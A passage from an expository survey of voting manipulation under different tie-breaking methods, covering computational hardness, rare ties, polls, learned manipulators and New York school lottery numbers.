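Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind extend the analysis to other rules in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking* (2012). A beneficial false report remains easy to compute under plurality with a runoff and under *Bucklin's rule*, which counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some option has the support of more than half the reporters. Under Copeland's rule and maximin, computing one is easy when the tie-breaking order is known but becomes hard when ties are broken randomly.

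One hard case for maximin is a reporter who dislikes the current winner and likes all the other options equally. If she cannot remove that winner from the tie, she wants as many other options in it as possible, and finding a report that does this is NP-hard. If she cares about only one option, she wants as few rivals in the tie as possible, and the problem is easy again.

These results also apply to a secret order if the reporter considers every order equally likely, since it is then equivalent to a random order for her. The protection is limited in both cases. Under Copeland's rule and maximin, only choosing the best of the possible ties is hard, and she can still use the greedy algorithm to find out whether she can make an option she prefers win alone.

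A tie-breaker can also make a useful false report hard to compute without being secret or random. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave an example from chess competitions, in which a tie under Copeland's rule goes to the option whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon constructed a tie-breaker that depends only on which options are tied. The set of tied options encodes a logic problem and a proposed solution. If the solution is correct, a designated option wins; otherwise, the alphabetically first tied option wins. To elect the designated option, a reporter may have to solve the logic problem. With this public tie-breaker, computing a useful false report is hard under Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and maximin, but remains easy under plurality.

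### Ties settled by a randomly drawn ballot

Organizers can also draw one of the submitted ballots and elect whichever tied option stands highest on it. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) report in *Ties Matter* that Debian and Wikimedia used this method as part of the Schulze voting rule. It can give the tied options very different chances from a uniform lottery. If half the reporters rank the options a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, all three tie under Borda's rule. A uniform lottery gives each a one-third chance, but a drawn ballot always elects a or c.

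Aziz and colleagues study a reporter who wants to give one option at least a certain chance of winning. Under a uniform lottery, only the number of tied rivals matters to her. When a drawn ballot breaks the tie, it also matters who the rivals are, because her favourite wins only if that ballot ranks it above all of them. Suppose that two rivals each rank above her favourite on ten ballots. If both rivals are in the tie, her favourite loses on ten ballots if these are the same ten, and on twenty if they are all different. She therefore wants rivals that rank above her favourite on many of the same ballots. If she has to let ten out of twenty possible rivals into the tie, there are 184,756 combinations to consider.

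This situation arises under *k-approval*, which gives one point to each of a reporter's top k options. She must award all k points, and some may go to options that then join the tie. Aziz and colleagues prove that the problem is hard if k can grow with the number of options, and easy if k is fixed. Borda's rule and Bucklin's rule also change from easy to hard.

The table compares the three ways of breaking ties for a single reporter. It includes *ranked pairs*, which builds a group ranking by accepting majority comparisons from most to least decisive, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. The last column uses the narrower goal of electing one particular option.

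| Rule | Known order | Uniform lottery | Drawn ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, negative plurality, plurality with runoff | easy | easy | easy |
| k-approval, fixed k | easy | easy | easy |
| k-approval, growing k | easy | easy | hard |
| Borda, Bucklin | easy | easy | hard |
| Copeland, maximin | easy | hard | left open |
| Hare, ranked pairs | hard | hard | hard |

Aziz and colleagues also tested how much the extra difficulty matters under Borda's rule. They generated about 105,000 elections from each of four statistical models, with 3 to 128 options and up to 129 reporters. Only 2% to 4% of the elections produced ties. In about 99% of those, the best report against a uniform lottery was also the best report against a drawn ballot. A reporter could therefore solve the easy problem and seldom do worse than by solving the hard one. Even a brute-force search with a one-hour limit found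 the best report in all but seven elections.

### Knockout schedules drawn after the vote

In a knockout, options meet in pairs, and the one that more reporters prefer advances. A Condorcet winner wins under any schedule. If the majority comparisons form a cycle, the schedule determines which option wins, so it acts much like a tie-breaker. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), compare a schedule known in advance with one that the organizers draw after the votes are in. They consider a coalition whose members' votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do.

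A coalition that knows the schedule can easily work out a false report. It starts with the first round and works out which options it could get through each part of the draw. The coalition can make an option win a section if it can get the option through the option's own half and make it beat at least one possible winner of the other half. To do both with the same votes, the members rank everything in the option's half above everything in the other half.

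If the organizers draw the schedule after the vote, the same task is hard with as few as seven options. In Conitzer and Sandholm's construction, the coalition controls only the comparisons among three options, a, b and c. The coalition's favourite has the best chance of winning if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The members can produce this cycle only if they can split into two groups of equal total weight, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is NP-hard.

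A late draw therefore adds computational protection, but not against every misreporter. With seven options, a single reporter has only 5,040 rankings to try, and a coalition with equal weights can also check its possibilities in polynomial time. Even unequal weights may not make the computation hard if they are small. Conitzer and Walsh note, for a similar result about negative plurality, that a standard technique solves the number-splitting problem quickly when the weights are small.

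*Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* extends the idea to other rules by adding one knockout round before the main count. The organizers can publish the pairings before the vote, draw them afterwards, or draw them in stages as they collect the votes. Conitzer and Walsh report that the combined rule is often computationally hard to manipulate, and that the problem can be in classes considered harder than NP, depending on when the pairings are announced. But these proofs assume that the number of options can grow without limit.

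### Hard in the worst case

An NP-hardness proof shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm call this a weak guarantee, since many or even most elections may still be easy to manipulate. *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* explains that the standard assumption about NP-hard problems rules out only algorithms that handle every case, always find the best answer and run in polynomial time. A reporter can still use an algorithm that lacks one of these properties.

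When there are few options, a voter can find a useful false report without a polynomial-time algorithm. Five options allow only 120 rankings, and the benchmark from Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tries them all. It also tests random ballots in elections with five voters and three to five options. When some misreport would have helped the voter, a random ballot helped more often under Hare's rule, where such a misreport is hard to compute in general, than under Borda's, where it is easy (30% of the time compared with 13%).

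More options do not necessarily protect Hare's rule either. Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 1.62^m, where m is the number of options. For 20 options this factor is about 15,500, while there are 2.4 quintillion ways to rank the options. In Walsh's experiments, the algorithm often found misreports quickly even with hundreds of options.

Approximate methods also work well. Under Borda's rule, it is hard to compute whether two reporters acting together can elect a given option. But a simple greedy method, which builds the reporters' rankings one at a time, needs at most one more reporter than the smallest number that could succeed.

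Recent tests on real preferences support the same conclusion. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, used software to check whether any coalition could gain by misreporting. He derived about 21,000 lists of reports from some 2,400 real ones, taken from Netflix ratings and political elections, with 3 to 11 options and at least 1,000 voters each. For lists with five or more options, the software determined the answer in nearly every case for almost all the rules, including several for which even finding the winner is NP-hard. Dodgson's rule had the most undecided cases, at about 5%. These results show how little protection computationally hard rules give in practice, but they do not test uncertain tie-breakers, because Durand used a known tie-breaking order. The closest evidence on uncertain tie-breakers is still the experiment by Aziz and colleagues.

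The effort of working out a profitable false ballot may still deter people. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that it can under Hare's rule. The effort matters less when software does the voting. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that an expert needs to design a voting algorithm only once, and any number of software agents can then use copies of it.

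*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) argues that NP-hardness is no longer a very good defence, because general-purpose solvers now handle many NP-hard problems efficiently. It also argues that a manipulator's main obstacle is finding out what the others prefer.

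## How ignorance of the other reports combines with an uncertain tie-breaker

Most of the results so far assume that the reporter knows the other reports. In practice she usually has to guess them, and her expectation of how a tie would break matters only if the other reports leave the result close enough for her own to create, remove or alter a tie.

### Adding up the near-ties

Call each possible list of the other reports a situation. In most situations a misreport leaves the choice set as it was, so the expected gain comes only from the situations in which it doesn't:

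expected gain = sum of (probability of the situation) × (value of the choice set after the misreport − value after the truth)

In a plurality vote over three options, a reporter values c at 1, b at t and a at 0. She is considering naming b instead of c. The table lists the situations, before she reports, in which two options are close and the third is too far behind to matter. The last three columns give her gain from the misreport under a uniform tie lottery and under two known tie-breaking orders.

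| Before she reports | Lottery | Order a, b, c | Order c, b, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b level | t/2 | t | 0 |
| a one ahead of b | t/2 | 0 | t |
| a and c level | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| a one ahead of c | −1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| b one ahead of c | −(1 − t)/2 | 0 | −(1 − t) |
| b and c level | −(1 − t) | −(1 − t) | −(1 − t) |
| c one ahead of b | −(1 − t)/2 | −(1 − t) | 0 |

Suppose that, for each pair of options, she considers the listed margins equally likely. Let p(ab), p(ac) and p(bc) be the probability of any one of those margins. Every column then gives the same result:

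expected gain = t × p(ab) − p(ac) − 2(1 − t) × p(bc)

The tie-breaking order determines which margin makes her report decisive, but knowing the order doesn't help her if she can't tell a tie from a one-vote lead. Hiding the order or breaking ties by lottery therefore does nothing to deter her from misreporting.

The tie-breaker matters again when she can tell neighbouring margins apart. If she knows that an even number of others will report and that all of them will name a or b, neither can lead by exactly one vote among them. Naming b then helps her if the others tie and a stands above b in the tie-breaking order, but changes nothing if b stands above a. Small committees are often in this position.

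If all close results become rarer in the same proportion, the expected gain shrinks by that proportion and keeps its sign. Let t be 0.8, p(ab) 1%, and p(ac) and p(bc) 0.1% each. The misreport is then worth 0.0066 on average. If close results are ten times rarer, it is worth 0.00066, and she should still lie if she doesn't mind lying. But if she would give up 0.001 to avoid lying, she will lie in the first case and be honest in the second. In a large group, a mild preference for honesty can therefore be enough to keep her honest, whatever the tie-breaker is.

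### How rare ties are

If each of n reporters chooses between two options by tossing a coin, the probability of a tie is about 8% for 100 reporters, 0.8% for 10,000 and 0.08% for a million, falling in proportion to 1/√n. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proves that the same rate holds for many rules with three or more options when every ranking is equally likely, including plurality, Borda's rule, Hare's rule and maximin. Copeland's rule is an exception, because its probability of a tie does not approach zero as the group grows.

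Ties among three or more options are rarer than two-way ties. Under plurality and Borda's rule, the probability of a three-way tie falls in proportion to 1/n when such a tie is possible. Xia points out that Alabama's 2019 code requires the sheriff to draw lots if the top two candidates for a county office tie, but does not cover a tie among three.

These rates depend on opinion being evenly balanced. If each reporter picks the first of two options with probability 55%, the chance of a tie is about 5% for 100 reporters, 0.02% for 1,000 and one in 10^24 for 10,000. Xia shows that the chance of a tie also falls exponentially as reporters are added whenever their average leanings clearly favour one option.

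Real groups are often small, and their preferences follow neither pattern. Among 307 lists of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, Xia found ties in 1.6% under Borda's rule, 4.6% under plurality, 7.5% under Hare's rule and 31.3% under negative plurality. Most of the ties under negative plurality came from lists with more options than reporters, where inevitably no one ranks several of the options last.

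A group of reporters can overturn a larger lead than one person can. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proves that if every ranking is equally likely, the chance that some coalition of at most B of the n reporters can gain by misreporting grows in proportion to B/√n until it levels off. For a single reporter under Borda's rule or Hare's rule, earlier work had shown only that the chance lies between order 1/n^67 and order 1/√n. Xia's result shows that it is of order 1/√n. If an adversary can instead alter a fixed share of the reports, however small, the probability stops falling as n grows.

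A voter who misreports as part of a group may not know how many others will do the same. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, give an example with 94 voters under Borda's rule. Honest reports give a 96 points, b 99 and c 87. Seventeen voters rank the options a, b, c, and each could report a, c, b instead to lower b's score. If between four and eight do so, a wins. If ten or more do so, c wins, which is their least favourite. The tie-breaker matters only if exactly three or nine of them misreport, so a voter who can't coordinate with the others faces more risk from not knowing how many will misreport than from not knowing how ties will be broken.

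### When she has no idea who is ahead

In 1988 Claude d'Aspremont and Bezalel Peleg proposed a standard for reporters who don't know the other reports but can assign probabilities to them. A rule is *ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible* for given beliefs if reporting honestly maximizes each reporter's expected utility under every utility function that fits her ranking. Equivalently, no misreport can raise her probability of getting her favourite, or one of her top two, or one of her top three, and so on.

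The simplest beliefs are uniform and independent, meaning that a reporter thinks each of the others is equally likely to submit any ranking, regardless of what the rest do. Suppose four people vote by plurality and one of them prefers c to b and b to a. The other three can vote in 27 equally likely ways. The table shows how many of these make each option win, with a tie broken by lottery counted as a fraction of a win for each tied option.

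| Tie-breaker | She names | c wins | b wins | a wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known order b, a, c | c | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Known order b, a, c | b | 4 | 19 | 4 |
| Uniform lottery | c | 16 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Uniform lottery | b | 5.5 | 16 | 5.5 |

Under the known order, falsely naming b raises her chance of getting one of her top two options from 20/27 to 23/27. She gains by lying if b is worth more than 3/4 of what c is worth to her. Under the lottery, lying only swaps the chances of b and c, so she never gains by it. The same is true of a secret order if she thinks every order is equally likely.

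An uncertain tie-breaker makes honesty the best choice in this case, and the reason extends beyond plurality. If a rule treats the options alike, the tie-breaker favours none of them, and she has uniform beliefs about the other reports, then an option's chance of winning depends only on where she ranks it. Under rules such as plurality and Borda's, moving an option up never lowers its chance. Reporting her true ranking therefore gives her favourite the best chance, her second choice the next best, and so on. A known tie-breaking order removes this symmetry, but the effect shrinks in large groups as neighbouring margins become almost equally likely.

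Uniform beliefs are a very special case. In the formula for near-ties, let t be close to 1, so that she likes b almost as much as c. Her gain from naming b is then close to p(ab) − p(ac). If she thinks a close race between a and b is even slightly more likely than one between a and c, she gains by lying for some value of t. If she thinks the opposite, someone with the same beliefs who ranks the options b, c, a can gain by naming c. Neither lie helps only if the two races are thought exactly equally likely, and a reporter who has heard anything about who is ahead will rarely believe that. In 2004 Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen proved a general version of this result. They showed that with three or more options, for almost all independent beliefs, the only rules that meet d'Aspremont and Peleg's standard and always elect a unanimous favourite are dictatorships.

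### Misreports that are safe given what she knows

Some reporters know which situations are possible but not how likely each one is. Vincent Conitzer, Toby Walsh and Lirong Xia studied such reporters in 2011, and *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine, 2018) restates their definition of a *dominating manipulation*. This is a misreport that gives the reporter a result at least as good as honesty in every situation she considers possible, and a better one in at least one of them. Berzi and colleagues use the same test. A dominating manipulation is the counterpart of a safe misreport under a secret order, except that the reporter is uncertain about the other reports instead of the order.

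A reporter who knows all the other reports faces only one possible situation, so any profitable misreport is a dominating manipulation and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. If she knows nothing about them, she has to allow for every combination of other reports. Under plurality, her vote may decide between her favourite and an option she dislikes, so abandoning her favourite could hurt her. Bakhtiari and colleagues add that she can never be certain of gaining, because everyone else might share her ranking, in which case her favourite wins anyway. Veselova and Karabekyan report in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information* that Conitzer, Walsh and Xia proved that an uninformed reporter has no dominating manipulation under Borda's rule or any rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

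A voter with partial information may know that some lie would help her without knowing which one. Suppose that her favourite can't win and that x, her least favourite, comes first in a known tie-breaking order. She has heard that x is level with either a or b, but not which. Naming whichever candidate is level with x would elect that candidate. Bakhtiari and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge from knowing one particular lie that works in every situation. The test for a dominating manipulation doesn't require the stronger kind. She can name a, because if b is the one level with x, then x wins, as it would have done anyway.

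### What an opinion poll gives away

Annemieke Reijngoud and Ulle Endriss introduced a model of such partial knowledge in 2012. In their model, everyone answers a poll honestly, and the organizers publish a summary of the answers. Each person then looks for a dominating manipulation, given the summary and her own ranking. *Information, interaction and manipulation in voting* (Veselova, 2023) compares five summaries: all the rankings, the options' scores, their order of finish, the choice set, and the final winner after an alphabetical tie-break.

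One of her examples has three reporters and uses plurality. The first reporter ranks the options a, b, c and learns only that c would win. Either both others named c, or one named b and the other c, and c won a three-way tie. Naming b instead of a changes nothing in the first case and elects b in the second, so it is a dominating manipulation. It would work in 8 of the 12 pairs of rankings the others might have.

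Veselova assumes that the reporter knows the tie-breaking order, but in this example the reporter doesn't need to. If the organizers kept the order secret and announced only that c would win, she could reason the same way, provided they use the same order in the real vote. If they announced the three-way tie instead, she would face the same situation as in the three-reporter election from the first section, where naming b is a gamble. The winner's name is therefore more useful to her than a list of the tied options, because she can infer from it the one fact about the order that she needs. She would lose this advantage if the organizers broke the tie in the real vote with a new lottery draw.

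Veselova and Karabekyan calculated how often at least one reporter has a dominating manipulation under 12 rules, with three options and 3 to 20 reporters. When everyone sees all the rankings, this happens in at most 40% of lists. When reporters learn only the final winner, the share is close to 100% for groups of more than six under every rule except Copeland's and negative plurality. For negative plurality, the share is zero. Under that rule, a reporter can change the result only by ranking another option last in place of her least favourite, and for all she knows this would make her least favourite win.

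People who know less have more reasons to lie because the test counts any lie that might help and can't hurt. Someone who knows only that her least favourite is winning will often find such a lie, even if the lead is far too large for her to overturn. Veselova and Karabekyan note that the chance of success is rather small. A slight drawback to lying would remove these incentives.

The tie-breaker affects the theory in one place. Veselova proves that under plurality with m options, if people learn the choice set, the share of lists in which someone has a dominating manipulation approaches 1 − 1/m as the group grows. The share falls short of 1 because of the option that comes first in the alphabetical order. When that option wins alone, it leads by at least one vote, so one person can at most create a tie, which that option would still win. When any other option wins alone, someone who ranks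 it last can safely name a rival that comes before it in the order, because if the lead is exactly one vote, the rival would win the resulting tie.

Hiding the order would remove this exception. Nobody would know which option wins all its ties, so anyone who ranks the winner last could hope that a rival ranks above it in the order. The share of lists would then approach 1, which with three options is a rise from two-thirds. An announced lottery would have the same effect, because a chance of a better option is better than the certainty of the worst one. The exception also doesn't apply to like-minded reporters who act together, since they can overturn a lead of more than one vote. Veselova proves that their share approaches 1 even with a known order.

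### Expecting others to lie as well

All of this assumes that the other reporters will be honest. Veselova and Karabekyan also consider a reporter who realizes that others have incentives to lie too. She lies only if her lie is safe both when everyone else is honest and when everyone else who has a dominating manipulation uses it. The table gives the share of lists in which someone still has a reason to lie, for three options, 20 reporters and alphabetical tie-breaking.

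| What the poll reveals | Plurality | Borda | Negative plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of finish | 42% | 13% | 0% |
| Choice set | 38% | 29% | 0% |
| Final winner only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row reverses the earlier result. Suppose c is winning and our reporter, who ranks the options a, b, c, thinks of naming b. People who rank them b, a, c have the same problem and will think of naming a. If enough of them do, a may be about to win, and her switch to b could make b or even c win instead. Veselova and Karabekyan prove that for every scoring rule and number of options, there is a group size beyond which nobody has a reason to lie if people know only the final winner.

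Whether organizers should publish the tie or only its resolution depends on what reporters expect of one another. Publishing only the winner gives reporters who expect others to be honest more reasons to lie, and gives those who expect others to be strategic fewer. The poll studies all break ties by a fixed alphabetical order, so none of them measures the added effect of a hidden order.

### Teaching a neural network to misreport

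Working out every situation that fits a poll is laborious, but a reporter could instead learn from practice which lies tend to help. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, tests this with more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes, trained on simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network receives one voter's utilities and a summary of the electorate's honest preferences, then chooses a ranking to submit. It learns from examples with the best rankings labelled. A lottery with equal odds settles any tie for the win, so the networks face both kinds of uncertainty.

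The researchers score a network by its average gain over honest reporting, as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst options. A network can score below zero because it has no access to the other ballots and may misreport when an honest ballot would do better. For comparison, they calculate the gain of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot.

The most useful simple summary was a list of which options beat which in majority comparisons. Large enough networks given only this list learned to profit under all eight rules in two of the three models that generated the elections. One of those two models draws every utility at random, and the other gives voters rankings that cluster around a common one. Adding the sizes of the majorities helped substantially only under Borda's rule and Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda.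 The number of first places for each option was much less useful. With six options, it led to clear profits only under plurality, where the options' order by first places worked about as well.

The rules differed greatly:

- Borda's rule was highly manipulable even with limited information, and smaller networks could learn to exploit it than some other rules required.
- Hare's rule resisted the networks well, although an ideal manipulator gains more from it than from some of the other rules. The version in the study follows every possible way of breaking ties during the eliminations.
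- Maximin and Split Cycle, a rule that discards the weakest majority in every cycle, were the least manipulable overall. In the third model, which places voters and options on a plane, even the best networks failed to profit from either.

Knowing the honest choice set was enough to achieve 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under Hare's rule. Under maximin and Split Cycle, the same knowledge produced almost no gain or a loss. With more options, the ideal manipulator gained more from lying, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

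A committee may thus protect itself better by choosing a rule that is hard to exploit with poor information than by anything it does about ties. However, the experiments can't isolate the effect of the tie-breaking lottery, because every network faced the same lottery. They also don't show what would happen if every voter used such a network, since only one voter in each election was strategic.

### Partial trust in a poll

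Real reporters often trust a poll to some degree without being able to give exact odds. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) models plurality voters in this position. Each voter divides her confidence among sets of possible scores, placing perhaps 50% on scores very close to the published ones, 30% on a wider range and 20% on a wider one still. For each set, she works out the best and the worst effect of changing her vote. Weighting these by her confidence gives her an upper and a lower expected gain. A cautious voter changes her vote only if the lower figure isn't negative and the upper one is positive, while other voters weigh the two figures against each other. A cautious voter who puts all her confidence in a single set is looking for a dominating manipulation.

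Surugue and Destercke also let voters change their votes repeatedly as new scores come in. They prove that voters eventually stop changing if they are sufficiently pessimistic and have less confidence in scores further from the published ones. Voters who treat all nearby scores as equally likely may never stop. In an example with ten voters and four options, one voter switches from d to a, another switches from c to a, then each switches back, and the cycle can repeat.

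One of their small elections has three voters and lets us vary both kinds of uncertainty. The first voter will name c. The second hesitates between a and b but leans towards a. The third prefers b to c and c to a, and is deciding whether to name c instead of b. She puts half her confidence in the second voter naming a, and half in the vaguer claim that he will name a or b. An improvement counts as 1 and a worse result as −1.

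Under a known alphabetical order, if the hesitant voter names a, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, which a wins, so switching to c improves the result. If the hesitant voter names b, an honest vote elects b, and switching makes the result worse. The lower expected gain is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0 and the upper one is 1, so even a cautious voter switches.

Surugue and Destercke keep the alphabetical order fixed. Holliday and Pacuit's work on secret rules instead assumed known ballots, to simplify a first study. Suppose the order in this election is secret and the voter considers every order equally likely. In the three-way tie, switching to c helps her if a would have won, hurts her if b would have won, and changes nothing if c would have won, so her average gain is 0. The lower expected gain falls to −1/2 and the upper one to 0, so she stays with b, her true favourite.

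## How a secret tie-breaker is learned, and how a late draw prevents it

The voter in the last example stays honest only because she considers every order equally likely, so how well a secret order works depends on how much reporters can find out about it.

### What knowing the order is worth

In the three-reporter plurality election, reporter 3 values c at 1, b at t and a at 0. If she is honest, all three options tie. Let qa, qb and qc be the probabilities she gives to each of them winning that tie. Honesty is then worth qc + t × qb, and naming b is worth t. Lying pays when

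t > qc/(qa + qc).

If b is first in the order, it wins whether she lies or not, so the probability qb matters only because it determines how much probability is left for a and c. With equal probabilities the threshold is 1/2, as under an announced uniform lottery. If she thinks a has a 60% chance and b and c have 20% each, the threshold falls to 1/4. If she thinks c has the 60% chance and a and b have 20% each, it rises to 3/4.

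If t is 0.4, a reporter with uniform beliefs stays honest and expects (1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.467. A reporter who knows the order names b when a is first and is honest otherwise. She gets 0.4 if a or b is first and 1 if c is first, so she averages 0.6 across the orders. Knowing the order is therefore worth 0.133 to her. In general it is worth t/3 if t is at most 1/2 and (1 − t)/3 if t is higher. The value peaks at 1/6 when t is 1/2, where an uninformed reporter is indifferent between honesty and naming b.

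This harms reporter 1, whose favourite is a. If reporter 3 is uninformed and honest, each option wins a third of the time. If she is informed, b wins two-thirds of the time and a never wins.

Reporter 3 also does worse if she guesses wrong. If the organizers drew the order at random but she suspects it is alphabetical, she names b and gets 0.4 instead of an expected 0.467.

### What past ties reveal

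If the organizers reuse a secret order, every tie they settle in public reveals that the winner ranks above the other tied options. The table shows how one earlier tie between two options would change reporter 3's beliefs and her threshold if she first considered all six orders equally likely.

| Earlier tie | qa | qb | qc | Lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | if t is above 1/2 |
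| a beat b | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | if t is above 1/3 |
| a beat c | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | always |
| b beat c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | always |
| c beat b | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | if t is above 2/3 |
| b beat a | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | never |
| c beat a | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | never |

Seeing how a single tie between a and c was broken helps her as much as seeing the whole order. If a won, c can't win the three-way tie, so she names b and gets 0.4. If c won, a can't win the three-way tie, so she is honest and gets 1 with probability 2/3 and 0.4 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. The two cases are equally likely, so she expects 0.6 overall, the same as if she had seen the whole order.

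Learning a complete order takes longer. Five options have 120 possible orders. Six ties between pairs can distinguish at most 64 of them and seven can distinguish 128, so nobody can be sure of sorting five options with fewer than seven. Seven are enough for an observer who can choose the pairs:

1. She sees a tie between a and b, one between c and d, and one between the two winners. Suppose a beats b, c beats d, and a beats c. Then a, c and d are in that order, and b is somewhere below a.
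2. She places e among a, c and d with two more ties, first against c and then against a or d.
3. At most three options other than b are now below a. She places b among them with two more ties, starting with the middle one.

Observers can rarely choose which options tie. If each tie is between two of the five options at random, they need about 21 ties on average to learn the full order, because only a direct tie can show which of two adjacent options ranks higher. A national electorate might take centuries to produce that many ties, but a program that combines a handful of reports thousands of times a day could produce them in an afternoon. Anyone who can run the tie-breaker privately on invented ties, as users of a language model often can, doesn't have to wait for real ones.

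If the organizers instead make a fresh draw for every tie, observers can learn only whether the draws are fair, even from a long series of results.

Reporters may also learn something about the rule from the organizer's decision to hide it. With three options and six reporters, hiding whether the rule is Borda's or Hare's reduces safe misreports only if the organizer intends to use Borda's. Holliday and Pacuit note that a sophisticated reporter could therefore infer that the rule is Borda's. They conclude that an organizer who expects such reporters should hide the rule only if the uncertainty leads to fewer misreports than either rule alone.

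A reporter can draw the same inference from a hidden order. In the five-reporter plurality election, the fifth reporter would have no reason to abandon d if the organizers announced an order with a above c. If she believes that they foresaw a tie between a and c and wanted honest reports, she can take their silence as a sign that c is above a.

### Sincere and sophisticated families

Some people can exploit a rule better than others. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez studied the consequences in 2008, using a model of the admissions procedure that Boston's public schools had recently abandoned. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, then those who had ranked it second, and so on. A family that ranked an oversubscribed school first could therefore miss out on its second choice as well.

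Pathak and Sönmez divided families into sincere ones, who list schools in their true order, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best list given what everyone else does. In equilibrium, sincere families in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. In the equilibrium that is best for families, sophisticated families do at least as well as they would under a procedure that rewards honesty, so they have no reason to want to switch to one.

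Boston published its rule, so these families had equal access to it but differed in how skillfully they used it. A secret tie-breaker can create a gap that skill does not close, because a sincere reporter who studies the rule still won't find the tie-breaking order written down anywhere.

### New York's lottery numbers

New York City's school admissions use a tie-breaker that officials first hid and later disclosed. Families rank schools, and a central algorithm assigns the seats. Applicants in the same priority group are tied, and each has a random number that decides who gets in if seats run short. In an example from NYC Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions*, a school has 15 seats. All ten applicants in the first priority group get in, and the random numbers determine which five of the ten in the second group get the remaining seats.

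Marian (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*, describes how parents obtained the numbers. The city's education department at first refused to share them, arguing in part that families could not understand such long strings of characters. Parents then campaigned to have the numbers released under the state's freedom of information law. The department gave out numbers on request after the 2021 match, posted them a week before the deadline in 2022, and made them available from the start of the 2023 season.

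Families still had to work out what a string of 32 letters and digits meant. Marian used survey results from parents to establish that the system sorts the strings from left to right, so the first two characters place a child to within 0.4 percentage points. She also used the survey to estimate how good a number each school had required. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that families shared tip sheets in Facebook groups. Marian's simulations show that among 60,000 applicants a given string lands at almost the same percentile every time. NYC Public Schools nevertheless tells parents that a random number cannot determine a child's chances on its own, because they also depend on the other applicants' numbers. That reasoning is true of a small pool.

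Few of the families who pooled this knowledge had low incomes. The share was between 7% and 9% among those who answered the survey, compared with about 72% among applicants. Marian made the results public, but they covered only about a quarter of the high schools, mainly those that interested the families who took part.

The share of survey respondents who got no place on their list fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. This is weak evidence that disclosure helped, because the parents who requested a number in 2021 were probably those unhappy with the result, while most of the 2023 respondents had been able to consult the earlier surveys. Citywide, the figure was 7% in both 2021 and 2022, and Marian had no figure for 2023.

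The effect of disclosure on families' applications still appears to be unmeasured. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) says that measuring it in real markets will take field data. The closest field evidence comes from a trial of programme recommendations. Since the 2024–25 season, the city has shown every applicant an estimate of their chances at each programme, based partly on their random number. In the trial, described in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), some applicants were also sent a list of nearby, high-performing programmes where the estimate was at least 99%. Of the 444 who received a list, 16.4% applied to a programme on it. Of the 822 who did not, 10.5% applied to a programme that would have been on theirs. Everyone in the trial could see their own number, so the difference measures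 the effect of the recommendations and not of disclosure, but it suggests that families act on information about their chances.

Huang and Zhang tested disclosure in a laboratory with 240 university students. Groups of six competed for three schools with two places each, and each participant could apply to only one school. All ranked the schools the same way. When their numbers were hidden, too many applied to the better schools and only 68% got a place. When they knew their numbers, those with bad numbers applied elsewhere and 96% got a place. Another experiment, in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), also found that participants made fewer strategic mistakes when they knew more about their priority.

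Disclosure can do harm when applicants have different preferences. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, trace the harm to applicants with good numbers and weak preferences. Suppose two students compete for two schools with one place each, and each student may apply to only one school. The first values school A at 0.51 and school B at 0.49. The second values them at 0.99 and 0.01. Each knows the other's preferences.

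- If the numbers are hidden, the first student applies to B, because a certain 0.49 is better than an even chance of 0.51. The second applies to A. Together they get 1.48.
- If the numbers are public and the first student has the better one, she takes A. She gains 0.02, the second student loses 0.98, and together they get 0.52.

If the second student has the better number, disclosure changes nothing, so on average it lowers the total from 1.48 to 1. Naghizadeh and Wang also prove that telling students roughly where they stand can result in fewer of them getting a place than telling them exactly or not at all.

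These numbers break ties between applicants, while a voting tie-breaker breaks ties between options. An applicant with a bad number can try for a different place and leave the first one to somebody else, so disclosure can help everyone. A vote has one winner for the whole group, so when reporter 3 uses her knowledge to replace a with b, everyone who prefers a to b is worse off. The incentive to lie also differs. Marian notes that families should always rank the schools they list in their true order, whatever their number. Knowing the number only helps them choose schools for a short list, and the city lifted its limit of 12 choices for the 2024–25 season.

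### When secrecy hurts the organization that relies on it

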